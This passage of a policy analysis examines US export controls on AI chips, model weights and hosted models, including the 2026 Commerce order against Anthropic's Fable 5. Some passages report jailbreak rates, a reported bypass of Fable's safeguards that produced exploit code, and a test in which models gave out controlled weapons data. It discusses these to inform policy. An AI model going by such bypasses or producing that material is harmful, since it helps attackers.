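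The evaluation could also conflict with the schedule. Evaluators would need to test the model as an attacker would use it, with the safeguards removed, and a model near the frontier might fail. The laboratory could then publish a weaker model, which fewer people would want, or nothing, which would defeat the purpose of a predictable schedule. Congress would have to decide whether the laboratory keeps its protection in the meantime. Keeping it would let the company gain from failing the test, while losing it would put pressure on the evaluators to pass a model they would otherwise reject. One solution would be to set the required capability relative to the best open model available, and to let a laboratory that fails keep its protection only for a fixed period while it prepares a substitute.

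A safe harbour also gives competitors a reason to talk to each other. Cooperation against fraudulent accounts could lead to discussions of prices, or to a shared understanding that nobody will publish anything too good. Each laboratory should therefore agree its schedule with a public authority, not with the others. The protection should cover only specific kinds of security information.

Finally, a company could meet every deadline for new releases and still stop maintaining the old ones. If the models are meant to serve as infrastructure, the commitment should also include security fixes and documentation for a stated number of years, which would cost the company little compared with the training run.

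The Manhattan Institute's security argument is good but somewhat overstated. It cites a 2025 US government evaluation in which DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests that used common jailbreaks (prompts designed to bypass safeguards), compared with 8% for the American reference models. It suggests that China may have chosen this weakness deliberately, but DeepSeek may equally have spent less on safety training. The same evaluation found that OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss was at least as hard to hijack as any DeepSeek model, which shows that a developer can publish a model without making it this easy to misuse. The Manhattan Institute also acknowledges that there is no public evidence of a state-planted backdoor (a hidden weakness that its maker can exploit) in any Chinese model.

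### Do free models undercut investment?

The most serious economic objection to supporting open models is that they might discourage companies from developing better ones. In July 2026, after the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, Dean Ball called open-weight models "inherently decelerationist", meaning that they slow progress by reducing the incentive to invest in frontier models. Ball is a former White House adviser on AI policy who now heads strategic futures at OpenAI, which earns most of its money from closed models. He argued that a world dominated by open-weight models would end in "full AI communism", with the state supplying AI as digital public infrastructure.

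Stout replied a week later on the law and economics blog Truth on the Market and thinks both claims misunderstand how markets create value. When cheaper products catch up with expensive ones, part of the market has become a commodity, and companies earn their profits elsewhere. Linux, the free operating system, took over many functions of Windows and macOS, yet became the basis of Android and much of the cloud business. Free models are little threat if customers keep paying for frontier models, and if customers stop, the better model wasn't worth the extra price. Stout adds that Ball can't plausibly claim both that the frontier remains valuable and that open weights will eliminate the investment needed to reach it.

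That last argument is incomplete, because a new model can be very valuable to the public while its developer captures too little of the value to recover the cost. Suppose a company spends $3 billion on a model and earns $500 million a month from it, after running costs, until a free equivalent appears. If its lead lasts eight months, the company earns $4 billion and makes a profit, but if the lead lasts five and a half months, it earns $2.75 billion and loses money, even though its customers were happy to pay throughout. These leads are the midpoints of the UK institute's two ranges, so Ball's worry is plausible.

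The example is pessimistic, however, because it assumes that all profit disappears the day the free model arrives. Stout, drawing on the technology analyst Ben Thompson, notes that customers care about the cost of completing a task, and that a company can keep them by being more efficient or a better fit. If the developer in the example earned just $50 million a month for another six months, it would take in $3.05 billion and break even. The effect on investment therefore depends on how long the lead lasts and how many customers stay afterwards, and it can't be determined from Ball's labels or the example of Linux.

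Usage figures don't show whether open models earn enough to pay for the next training run. Global Times reports that on 25 August 2026, open-weight models handled 54% of the tokens on Vercel's AI Gateway, a service that passes developers' requests to different models. Open models are usually cheaper per token, so their share of spending was probably lower.

Linux is also only a partial precedent. Many of the companies that fund it sell products that go with it, such as servers or cloud services. Nvidia has a similar reason to support open models, because they create demand for its chips. But companies can split the cost of Linux into small contributions over many years, whereas a frontier model needs a very large sum before anyone knows how good it will be. Meta tried using an open model, Llama, to support its other business, and had grown more cautious about this strategy by mid-2025.

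Stout is more convincing on "AI communism". In economics, a public good is something that one person can use without leaving less for others, and that nobody can easily be prevented from using. As Stout points out, the state doesn't have to provide public goods, and open-source software is the standard example of one that private parties supply. The existing public programmes also show little sign of a state takeover. The Swiss government pays for a modest model that competes with commercial ones, and the gigafactories depend on private investors. A government that wanted to replace the frontier companies would have to commit a budget many times larger than Switzerland's.

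Ball also complains, more narrowly, that China's open releases partly reflect its usual strategy of aggressive exports. Stout replies that this is a trade dispute and should be argued as one, with evidence of underpricing and injury. He doubts that the case would succeed, because a company that gives its models away can hardly raise prices later to recover its losses. But his own account of Linux suggests another way to recover them. Alibaba can give away Qwen and earn money from the cloud customers who run it. Recovering losses is also a test from the antitrust law on predatory pricing, whereas US anti-dumping law requires unfairly low prices and injury to a domestic industry. Anti-dumping law was written for imported goods, so applying it to a free download would be a further problem.

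Stout would protect investment by having companies stop the distillation of their hosted models. A company can see suspicious accounts, payments and patterns of questions on its service long before a regulator can, so he wants it to secure that service before anyone restricts open models. The Manhattan Institute's safe harbour would make securing the service easier, and could lengthen a developer's lead by slowing copying. The scheduled releases would then shorten that lead, but the company would know the date before it invested.

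## How an export licence works and how it was applied to model weights

Export control is mandatory, unlike the Manhattan Institute's plan, which would let each laboratory choose whether to accept a release schedule. A company needs the government's permission before it sends certain items abroad. BIS has long licensed exports of machine tools, chips and other dual-use goods. In January 2025 it added the weights of the most advanced closed AI models, under a category called 4E091. BIS never enforced the category and removed it in November 2026, but 4E091 is still the most detailed US attempt to apply export licensing to model weights.

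### From item to licence

Suppose that in the summer of 2026 a Californian company wants to sell servers with Nvidia H100 chips to a data centre in Malaysia owned by a Chinese company. The seller first checks whether the servers are subject to the US Export Administration Regulations (EAR). The regulations apply to almost everything located in the United States, to US-made goods anywhere, and to some foreign-made goods. They don't apply to information and software that are already public, which is why they don't cover open-weight models. The servers are in California, so the EAR apply.

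The seller then looks for the servers on the Commerce Control List, where each entry has a code. In 4A090, for example, the 4 stands for computers and the A for equipment. This entry includes computers whose chips have a total processing performance (TPP) of at least 4,800, or a lower figure if the chips are very dense. BIS calculates TPP, its measure of computing capacity, by multiplying the trillions of operations a chip performs per second by the length in bits of the numbers it works with. An H100 performs about 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 15,800, well above the threshold. Goods that are subject to the EAR but match no entry can usually be shipped without a licence.

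The seller next checks the destination. In the summer of 2026, BIS was not enforcing any destination-based licence requirement for sending these servers to Malaysia. But according to the law firm Baker McKenzie, BIS confirmed on 31 May 2026 that exporters need a licence to send such hardware to any company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China, wherever the data centre is. The same applies to companies with headquarters or ultimate parents in Macau and the other countries in BIS's Country Group D:5, which are under US arms embargoes. The intended use can also trigger a licence requirement, for instance if the buyer is developing weapons of mass destruction.

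The seller therefore needs a licence unless an exception applies. One exception lets companies send some advanced chips to Chinese buyers if they notify BIS 25 days in advance and it does not object. That exception excludes data-centre chips as powerful as the H100, so this seller has to apply for a licence.

BIS reviews applications with the Departments of Defense, Energy and State. Under a presumption of approval, it grants the licence unless it finds a reason not to. Under a presumption of denial, it refuses unless the applicant can make a strong case. It can also decide case by case. The standard of review can matter more than the list, and BIS can change it without changing the list. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) did so in January 2026, when it moved certain commercially available chips with a TPP below 21,000 to case-by-case review for end-users in China and Macau. The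 H100 is below that figure, so BIS might now approve a sale that it would previously have been expected to refuse.

### Control over things made abroad

The foreign direct product rule makes some foreign-made items subject to the EAR if they are produced with US technology, software or equipment. This closes much of the gap that would otherwise let companies avoid US controls by manufacturing abroad. For example, an AI chip made in Taiwan for a Japanese customer can be subject to US export rules if the factory relies on certain US-derived machines, even if the chip never enters the United States. BIS uses several versions of the rule, each with its own conditions on how the item was made and where it is going.

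In January 2025 BIS wrote a rule applying export controls to model weights, which AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025) reproduces. The rule in effect treated a model as a product of the chips it was trained on. If a French company trained a sufficiently large closed model in Paris on H100s, the weights became subject to the EAR because the chips were, and the company might need US permission to send its own model to Brazil. Compressing or fine-tuning the model would not have changed this.

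This gave BIS broad authority outside the United States on paper, but enforcing it would have been difficult. A shipment of thousands of chips leaves invoices and customs records, whereas a company can copy a model from Paris to São Paulo without involving anyone in the United States. BIS would probably have had to rely on companies complying because they wanted to keep buying American chips.

### The AI Diffusion Rule

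In its last week, the Biden administration published the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), a Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) rule usually called the AI Diffusion Rule. The rule controlled exports of both the chips needed to train advanced models and the weights that training produces. BIS was especially worried about the theft of weights because they are easy to copy.

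The rule required a licence for every destination, then relaxed this for some recipients. It divided the world into three groups of countries.

| Where the recipient is based | Advanced chips | Weights in category 4E091 |
|---|---|---|
| 18 allies | Generally no licence, after the buyer certifies how it will use the chips | No licence if the storage site meets security standards |
| China, Macau and other Country Group D:5 countries | Presumption of denial | Presumption of denial |
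| Everywhere else | Presumption of approval up to a national limit | Presumption of denial |

The 18 allies were Australia, Canada, Japan, New Zealand, Norway, South Korea, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and ten EU countries. The other 17 EU members were in the middle group, as were Switzerland, Israel, Singapore and India.

For countries in the middle group, the national limit was 790 million TPP for 2025 to 2027, or about 50,000 H100s. The National Law Review's *The Parting Blow* (2025) points out that India and the Solomon Islands would have had the same limit. There were two ways around this limit. Each buyer could receive about 1,700 H100s a year without a licence, and a data-centre operator that passed a security review could build up to the equivalent of 320,000 H100s in one country by 2027. BIS set that higher limit to keep approved operators about a year behind the computing clusters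 needed for the most advanced models.

The middle group fared much worse with weights. It had no national allowance for them, and the licence requirement depended on where a company was headquartered as well as where its data centre was. A French company could have stored controlled weights in Switzerland without a licence if the site was secure enough, but a Swiss company would have needed a licence to do the same in Paris, and BIS would have presumed against granting it.

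The security standards required an outside assessor to certify the site every year, the operator to vet staff, and the server rooms to have no windows. The operator also had to limit how fast data could leave. If a connection was fast enough to leak the whole model within six months, the operator could provide access only through a narrow, carefully reviewed interface. For a 1.5-terabyte model, this would have applied to any connection that could send more than about 95 kilobytes a second.

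The BIS rule did not restrict customers anywhere from using a controlled model through an app or API. US law treats the release of controlled technology to a foreign national inside the country as an export, known as a deemed export, but BIS exempted permanent employees of companies based in the United States or the allied countries. An Indian engineer with a permanent job at an American laboratory could therefore keep working on the weights.

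### Which models needed a licence

Category 4E091 covered closed models trained with at least 10^26 operations. The rule used the usual estimate of six operations per parameter for each training token. About two of these are used to produce an output, and four are used to calculate how to adjust the parameter. Operations used in any later fine-tuning also counted towards the total.

BIS excluded published weights, whatever their size. It also excluded many closed models by setting a threshold based on the best published model. The threshold was the estimated number of operations a developer would need to match that model on a combination of common benchmarks, using the most efficient published training methods. A closed model trained with fewer operations than this needed no licence.

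A company could also train a published model further and keep the result private. The new model stayed outside the category unless the extra training exceeded 2.5 × 10^25 operations or 25% of the matching figure, whichever was higher. The percentage was the higher limit when the matching figure was above 10^26 operations.

Suppose the best published model took 1.8 × 10^26 operations to train, but a developer using the most efficient published methods could match it with 1.6 × 10^26. Of three hypothetical models, some would then fall above the threshold and others below it.

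| Model | Training | Comparison | Licence needed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alder, closed | 400 billion parameters × 60 trillion tokens × 6 = 1.44 × 10^26 | Above 10^26, but below the matching figure of 1.6 × 10^26 | No |
| Birch, closed | 500 billion parameters × 80 trillion tokens × 6 = 2.4 × 10^26 | Above both | Yes |
| Cedar, a private version of the published model | 4.2 × 10^25 further operations | Above the limit of 4 × 10^25, which is 25% of 1.6 × 10^26 | Yes |

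Cedar needs a licence because the official text measures the 25% against the matching figure. This applies even though Cedar's developer started from a file that anyone could download. The National Law Review instead describes the 25% as a share of the operations used to train the most advanced open-weight model. That would put the limit at 4.5 × 10^25 operations, and Cedar would not need a licence.

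### How open releases raised the threshold

The matching figure rose whenever someone published a better model. If a new open release raised it to 2.5 × 10^26, Birch would drop out of the category without any decision by BIS. Cedar's limit would rise to 6.25 × 10^25, so Cedar would no longer need a licence either. A developer could work out its model's status from official guidance or ask BIS to confirm it.

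This sensibly avoided restricting American companies for no benefit, since a foreign government has little need to steal a closed model if it can download an equally good open one. But it also gave open developers, including Chinese ones, considerable influence over US policy. A strong open model from Alibaba could have freed several American laboratories to send their closed models abroad. An American laboratory could have done the same by publishing its own model, which the rule expressly allowed.

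The comparison was also imprecise. It used overall benchmark performance, so a closed model could be exempt despite being much better than any open model at hacking. BIS also compared numbers of operations rather than the models' abilities. Suppose a laboratory secretly found a way to train twice as efficiently. With 1.5 × 10^26 operations, it could build a model that would take 3 × 10^26 with published methods. In the example above, this model would be far ahead of the best open one but still below the matching figure, so its developer would need no licence.

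### From announcement to removal

Companies did not have to comply with the new licence requirements until 15 May 2025. Two days earlier, the Trump administration's Commerce Department announced that it would rescind and replace the rule. BIS said it would not enforce the requirements in the meantime. It called them "burdensome", according to a report at the time by Kharon, a company that researches trade and sanctions risks.

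However, the announcement did not remove the AI Diffusion Rule from the regulations. The rule had moved an older licence requirement for chips to a different part of the EAR. According to the law firm Holland & Knight (2026), companies asked whether that requirement still applied, and BIS confirmed in its May 2026 guidance that it did. That guidance would have applied to the Californian seller.

According to the law firm Pillsbury, Senator Elizabeth Warren asked the Comptroller General, who heads the Government Accountability Office, in November 2025 whether the press release announcing the decision not to enforce the rule was itself a rule. If it was, the department would normally have had to submit it to Congress.

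BIS sent a follow-up rule to the White House for review in February 2026. Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Sends AI Action Plan Final Rule to OMB* (2026) quotes an earlier official agenda that described a plan to rescind only "portions" of the AI Diffusion Rule. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) reports that a rule effective from 19 November 2026 formally rescinded the entire AI Diffusion Rule and removed both 4E091 and the foreign direct product rule for weights. The November rule mainly concerns chips and computing power rented abroad.

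Category 4E091 was therefore still in the regulations when the Commerce Department issued its order to Anthropic in June 2026. But enforcing 4E091 would not have had the same effect as the order, because the category restricted transfers of weights and did not cover hosted use.

### Is training compute a good threshold?

According to the law firm Perkins Coie, BIS chose training compute, the number of operations used to train a model, as a reasonable proxy for the model's performance. The main argument for this approach, given in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), is that developers have made models more capable largely by using more computing power, and that more capable models can do more harm because many of their abilities are dual-use and people use and rely on them more.

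A numerical threshold is also convenient for an export rule because developers can estimate before training whether a model will cross it, without waiting for officials to test the finished model. The threshold spares small developers too. An H100 running at 40% of its peak speed performs about 4 × 10^14 operations a second, so reaching 10^26 operations takes about 70 million chip-hours. At $2 an hour, that costs roughly $140 million, which few university departments could afford.

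But training compute is only a rough measure of how dangerous a model is. Better training methods let developers reach the same ability with fewer operations, so over time a fixed threshold misses models it was meant to catch. Developers can also improve a model's answers by letting it reason for longer, and the compute this uses doesn't count as training. The Bureau of Industry and Security warned that a model trained on chemical or biological data could help non-experts make weapons, but such a model could take far fewer than 10^26 operations to train.

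Distillation is another way to get more ability from less training, and BIS tried to account for it. If more than 10% of a model's training used unpublished data from a single other model, the developer had to add the operations used to generate that data to the model's total. If the other model's weights were also unpublished, the developer had to add the operations used to train it as well. For example, a model trained with 4 × 10^25 operations, a fifth of them on unpublished outputs from a closed model trained with 9 × 10^25, would count as more than 1.3 × 10^26. This rule suited companies that distilled their own models, but a company that copied a competitor's model through an API would rarely know how much compute the competitor had used.

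A fixed threshold may also catch too many models as training runs grow. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) discusses the 10^26 figure alongside the EU's threshold for systemic risk, which is ten times lower. BIS's threshold, also 10^26 operations, partly dealt with this problem because it could rise with open releases. The EU deals better with the opposite problem, that a threshold may miss dangerous models, because the Commission can designate models below its threshold as posing systemic risk. Category 4E091 did not allow this, so it excluded a closed model trained with 9 × 10^25 operations however dangerous the model was.

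Governor Gavin Newsom raised a similar objection in September 2024, when he vetoed a California AI safety bill and questioned whether cost and the number of computations were the right basis for regulation. Testing a model's abilities directly would be more accurate, but it takes time, and an exporter needs to know whether a transfer is legal before making it. A better rule would probably use the number of computations to decide which models the government should test and base the licence requirement on the results.

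## Whether using a hosted model counts as an export

Category 4E091 covered a model's weights but not customers' use of the model over the internet. In June 2026 the Commerce Department required a licence for that use too. It was the first time the US government had enforced export controls on access to an AI model, as Rozenshtein notes in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026). The department dropped the requirement 18 days later, before any court had decided whether it was lawful.

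### The order and the shutdown

On 9 June, Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which ran on the same underlying model. Fable had strong safeguards and was open to the public, while Mythos had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of partners for defensive security work. *Lawmakers demand answers on the administration's Anthropic restrictions* (Duncan, 2026) reports that officials had recently considered export controls because Anthropic had given a South Korean telecoms company access to Mythos, but held off when Anthropic revoked that access.

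Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick at 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June. It was an is-informed letter, a private notice that tells one company it now needs a licence for a named item. Anthropic would have to apply for a licence before exporting either model or giving any foreign national access to it, anywhere in the world. The order applied to anyone who was neither a US citizen nor a permanent resident, including Anthropic's own staff. News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) carries a Bloomberg report that Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties.

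According to Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), Anthropic had roughly 90 minutes to comply with the order and no reliable way to check its users' nationality in that time. Blocking foreign internet addresses would not have been enough, because the order also covered foreign nationals inside the United States, such as a Canadian working in Boston. So the company turned both models off for everyone.

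On 26 June Lutnick exempted a list of trusted partners from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. The list contained more than 100 US companies and federal agencies, Bove reports in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (2026). The exemption also covered the partners' foreign employees and Anthropic's own, but it did not apply to Fable 5. Lutnick kept the right to "reevaluate and adjust" the requirements, according to the Washington Examiner's *US releases Anthropic’s Mythos model to companies and agencies after block*.

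He lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. Mythos 5 returned only for a set of US organisations. Anthropic said in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that it was still coordinating with the government on access for its other partners, in the US and abroad. The government thus kept some influence over who could use Mythos 5 even after the licence requirement ended.

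### The disputed bypass

Lutnick did not explain in his letter what was wrong with the models. An administration official told Axios (*Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI*, 2026) that another company had claimed it could jailbreak Mythos, and that the government had unsuccessfully asked Anthropic to pause the release. Other accounts agree that the bypass concerned Fable's safeguards and that the company was Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power.

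Nobody disputes that Amazon's researchers got Fable to do something its safeguards were supposed to block, but accounts differ on how much it mattered. David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, said the bypass allowed the "operability of a cyber weapon" and that Anthropic had refused either to fix it or to withdraw the model. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes the method as little more than asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. Fable identified several vulnerabilities this way, and in one case it wrote code showing how an attacker could exploit the flaw.

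Anthropic then tried to reproduce the results with other models. Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could all find the same vulnerabilities. All eight models Anthropic tested on the exploit could reproduce it, including Haiku 4.5, one of its less capable models. If this is right, the marginal risk was close to zero, since an attacker could have got the same help from a model the government had not restricted. But Anthropic was testing a claim made in its own defence, and the comparison covers only what Amazon's researchers produced, not everything a skilled attacker might do with the same method.

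Before Fable returned, the company trained a new classifier for it (a smaller AI system that screens requests). The company says the classifier blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases but also stops more harmless coding requests than before.

At a congressional hearing in July, BIS head Jeffrey Kessler said the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's evaluation of the risks (S&P Global, 2026). Asked whether BIS had done its own analysis, he pointed to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing body. Anthropic says CAISI's researchers agreed that both the old and new safeguards were extraordinarily strong. Both accounts could be true if officials feared what the model could do after even a rare bypass. Outsiders can't settle the matter without seeing the government's evaluation.

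Some people also suspected that the export order was meant to punish Anthropic. The Pentagon had earlier labelled the company a supply-chain risk after it refused to allow certain military uses of its models, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the order. But later that month the government also asked OpenAI to limit its next release to selected partners, which makes it less likely that officials only wanted to punish Anthropic.

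### The weights as the export

Suppose a British hospital started using Fable 5 on 10 June to draft discharge letters. A doctor sends notes to a server in the United States and receives a draft. The order can lawfully cover this only if something in the exchange counts as an export.

The weights never left Anthropic's control, and the hospital never saw them, though they would be the most natural candidate for an export because they are the technology itself. Rozenshtein points out that a control on weights would have affected Anthropic's foreign employees, not its ordinary users.

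Lutnick did not rely on 4E091. The law firm Mayer Brown (2026) identifies two other legal grounds. The 2018 export-control statute lets the Commerce Department set interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. A separate regulation lets BIS require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military-intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia. Lutnick named the two models as the controlled items. According to the firm's analysis, republished by Mondaq (2026), Commerce had never before treated a model itself, as distinct from its weights or source code, as controlled technology.

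### Access as the export

For years, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had told companies that using someone else's computer over the internet was a service. In a January 2009 opinion, it concluded that renting out computing power was outside the Export Administration Regulations (EAR) because the provider "is not shipping or transmitting any commodity, software, or technology to the user" (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2009). The provider therefore had no duty to ask about customers' nationality. It might still need a licence if it sent controlled software or unpublished manuals to a customer, or if it knew that its service would directly help someone build chemical or biological weapons.

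In a January 2011 opinion, BIS decided that a cloud provider does not make a deemed export of its customers' controlled data to the foreign administrators who maintain its servers. But BIS did not address cases where a provider releases its own controlled technology to other foreign nationals, as Davis Wright Tremaine (2013) notes.

The closest precedent is the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Advisory Opinion on Cloud-based Storefronts* (2014). A company had asked about an online store whose customers used programs on the seller's servers instead of downloading them. BIS saw no export of software, because the user only sends data to the server and gets processed data back. The hospital uses Fable in almost the same way. BIS also said that "there may be export of technology in this context", but did not explain when.

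A 2016 rule narrows that opening. As Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains, BIS then took the view that a release has to reveal the technology, and that "theoretical or potential access" is not enough. A Fable user sees an answer but not the weights, the architecture or the code. In January 2026 the House of Representatives also passed a bill to give BIS the power to regulate remote access, which suggests the House doubted that BIS already had it. This is not conclusive, because legislators sometimes pass a law just to remove doubt.

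The government's best reply is that a hosted AI model differs from the services in those opinions. In the 2009 opinion, customers ran their own programs, which the provider could not see. Anthropic supplies the ability to find software flaws, which is what worried the Commerce Department. BIS had also warned that a change in the facts could change its answer. Even the 2014 opinion is a little odd, because, as Export Law Blog's *Some Clouds Do Have Silver Linings (or Not)* observes, a foreigner running Photoshop on an American server uses it just as if it were installed at home. Where the weights are stored would likewise matter very little to an intelligence service looking for a weakness in a power grid.

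Distillation strengthens this case because training a new model on a hosted model's outputs can give users something close to possession of the original. Anthropic has accused Chinese laboratories of doing this to Claude, so it would be hard for the company to dismiss the danger.

*Is Access to Fable an Export?* answers the distillation objection by comparing models to ordinary software. BIS's deemed-export rule covers source code, which programmers write and read, but not object code, the version that a computer runs, even though engineers can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it. By the same logic, the possibility of distillation should not turn a prompt into a release. This argument works better for a foreigner in Boston than for the British hospital, because sending object code abroad is still an export. For users abroad, the stronger reply is the 2014 opinion, under which nothing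 that counts as software leaves the server.

Distillation also depends on scale, since millions of exchanges may transfer an ability but a few hundred discharge letters won't. The risk of distillation would be a much better reason to require a licence for bulk querying, or for customers linked to a competing laboratory, than for every foreign user.

The order's breadth is the hardest part to defend. The military-intelligence regulation concerns a defined set of countries, but Lutnick applied it to all foreigners. In an analysis on Mondaq, Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities gave BIS some factual basis for worrying about foreign intelligence services, but finds no precedent for a requirement that applies regardless of country or use. The government could answer that spies lie about who they are, so a ban limited to Chinese and Russian users would be easy to evade.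 That is a sensible practical point, but a court might still ask why, for example, a hospital in Leeds posed this kind of risk.

Anthropic might also have argued that Fable was already public and therefore fell under the published exclusion. This argument looks weak, though *Is Access to Fable an Export?* considers it plausible. Anthropic described Fable as deployed to hundreds of millions of people, but none of them could download the model or pass it on.

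Other legal routes would also have had problems. The Treasury already restricts some cloud services under its Russia sanctions, which rest on an emergency-powers statute. But that statute protects "informational materials", which might include a model's answers, and the Treasury has no direct equivalent of the is-informed letter. Mayer Brown suggests that BIS could publish a control in 0Y521, a holding category on its control list. Every developer would then know which technical features require a licence, but BIS would still have to show that a prompt and its answer amount to an export.

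### The answers as the export

The user of a hosted model receives its answers but not its weights. Both the EAR and ITAR control information needed to develop, produce or use listed items, whether a person or a machine wrote it. Just Security's *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies* argues that existing law therefore already covers some of what AI models produce.

The Law Reform Institute, a US organisation, tested whether AI models produce technical data controlled under ITAR. It worked with an expert who had helped the State Department decide which items fall under ITAR. They asked publicly available models from four leading US developers about several kinds of weapons and military equipment. Every model produced information that would probably count as controlled technical data in at least one category. The testers asked straightforward questions and did not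 try to get around the safeguards.

The result is a proof of concept. Nobody built the items to check that the information was correct, and the institute keeps the categories secret to avoid helping others repeat the test. "At least one category" could mean anything from a single useful answer to a serious leak. But the test shows that developers can't assume their models produce only uncontrolled information.

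It gives less support to the June order. The institute tested for military data under ITAR, whereas Lutnick relied on the dual-use rules, the EAR. Rozenshtein thinks an answer that helps someone carry out a cyberattack might also count as controlled technology under the EAR. But Lutnick did not mention individual answers in his letter or specify which controlled items they would help anyone make or use. And even if some of Fable's answers need a licence, others, such as a discharge letter, do not. To justify a total ban on this basis, the Commerce Department would have to show that Anthropic's filters could not block the dangerous answers, so the dispute over Amazon's findings matters legally as well as technically.

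Treating answers as exports would also be difficult to administer. *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies* concludes that the exporter is most likely the company that developed the model and gives the user access. Civil liability for an illegal export is strict, so the company could be responsible even if a user tricked the model. But a chatbot has to answer within seconds, while an expert can take hours to decide whether technical information is controlled. The decision also depends on the recipient's nationality and location, which users can misstate.

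The company must also work out whether the information is already public. An answer copied from an open website is usually outside the EAR. But a model can combine scattered public facts into something nobody has published, and sending that result to one user does not make it public. ITAR is stricter because it recognises only certain ways of putting information into the public domain.

Just Security recommends that the government focus on the most sensitive fields, accept that no filter is perfect, and consider whether foreign models can provide the same information. This seems much more workable than enforcing the current rules literally, since every developer the institute tested might already be violating them.

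### Who reviewed the order

Kessler told the House Foreign Affairs Committee that the letter to Anthropic had not gone through the interagency review that licence applications receive, and did not have to. BIS does not necessarily follow the same process for is-informed letters as for licences.

That answer may be incomplete. Kessler described the procedure for is-informed letters, but Lutnick had also relied on the 2018 statute. On 18 June, four House members, two from each party, had asked Lutnick whether the department followed the statute's interagency and public-notice process before identifying the models as emerging technology (Office of Rep. Sam Liccardo, *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls*, 2026). They also asked whether unrestricted models, including open-weight ones, had the same capability.

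Anthropic accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wants it to do so through a transparent process set out in law. At the July hearing, Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, complained that officials increasingly make major policy through private letters instead of rules that apply to everyone.

The best defence of the letter is that it was urgent. If attackers could really have used Fable as a weapon, months of public consultation would have been useless. But urgency justifies only a short delay in explaining the decision, and the government had still given no official explanation when Duncan's report appeared six days later.

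The letter also gives the government influence over other companies. Ami Bera, a Democrat from California, asked how officials could make the next laboratory cooperate, given that the president's June executive order provides only for voluntary sharing of models before release. Kessler replied that companies now know BIS has "tools at our disposal". A developer that expects such a letter may accept conditions the law does not require.

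A lawsuit might have clarified whether BIS has this power. Legion LegalTech, a US company that makes software for litigators, sued on 23 June in the federal court in Washington. It was building its product with Fable 5, and some of its developers are Canadians working from Canada. Legion called the harm from the shutdown "immediate, irreparable and existential", according to Business Standard's *AI startup sues US over export curbs on Anthropic's advanced models*. It claimed a contractual right to use Fable and argued that the order exceeded the government's powers under the export-control statute. It also invoked the protection for informational materials.

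*Legion LegalTech v. United States* ended without resolving whether access is an export. *Legal Tech Co. Drops Suit After Anthropic Embargo Is Lifted* (Sawicki, 2026) reports that Legion voluntarily dropped its claims after the government withdrew the order. BIS can therefore still argue that access is an export, and the next company to receive such a letter can contest that.

### Foreign staff and safety evaluators

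The law is clearer inside a laboratory. A foreign engineer who works directly with controlled weights receives the technology itself, so the deemed-export rule can apply. The AI Diffusion Rule had exempted many permanent employees for this reason, but the June order at first exempted nobody. Rozenshtein warned that controls on foreign employees could exclude some of the researchers needed to fix the safeguards and, over time, make it very hard for American laboratories to recruit abroad.

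Safety evaluators face a similar problem even without a special order. To find out whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon, they ask it for dangerous information and record its answers, some of which may contain controlled, unpublished information. In *How U.S. Export Controls Risk Undermining Biosecurity* (2025), Bloomfield, Khawam and Schnabel describe an American in Washington who sends such results to a British colleague in California, which legally counts as an export to Britain.

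The licensing burden depends heavily on which rules apply. If a British evaluator tests what a model knows about producing the toxin ricin, the EAR may require no licence, because Britain belongs to the Australia Group, whose 43 members cooperate against chemical and biological proliferation. If the next test concerns anthrax modified for military use, ITAR may apply, and the laboratory would need the State Department's permission to share the results with that evaluator. ITAR has some exemptions for Britain, Canada and Australia, but they don't cover controlled information on biological agents.

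A first authorisation can take a month or more, whereas laboratories try to finish their evaluations within weeks. Laboratories can obtain permission for named people for several years, so the delay probably matters most when they need an outside specialist at short notice. They can also restrict the work to Americans, but many leading biosecurity experts are foreign. Bloomfield and colleagues don't count how many tests companies have delayed or dropped, so it is hard to say how much safety work the rules prevent. OpenAI did list export controls among the "regulatory roadblocks to safety testing" in an October 2025 submission to the White House.

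Even American evaluators face some uncertainty. US persons may not knowingly provide services that could assist the development of biological weapons, and BIS has not clearly said that good-faith testing is allowed. Bloomfield and colleagues think it should be, and ask for official guidance saying so. They also propose an exception for approved organisations that screen their staff, keep records and accept audits. Companies could already adopt some of these measures through technology control plans, which universities and defence firms use to manage foreign employees' access.

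The rules help safety in one way, because a company that may be liable for controlled information in its model's answers has a reason to find out what the model will reveal. An exception for evaluators would keep that incentive while letting foreign specialists do the testing. A similar exception for security work would have helped in June, when the order barred Anthropic's foreign researchers from the model whose safeguards the company was trying to improve.

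## Controls on computing power rented abroad

Shipping chips overseas is clearly an export, but whether a prompt to a hosted model is one remains unsettled. Chips are also much easier to control than models, because few companies can make advanced chips and nobody can copy a chip like a file. A large installation draws a lot of electricity, and officials can visit it and count the machines. US authorities made such a visit to Megaspeed, a Singaporean data-centre company, before opening a criminal investigation into it in 2025, according to NPR's *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout* (2026). Megaspeed says its business is lawful.

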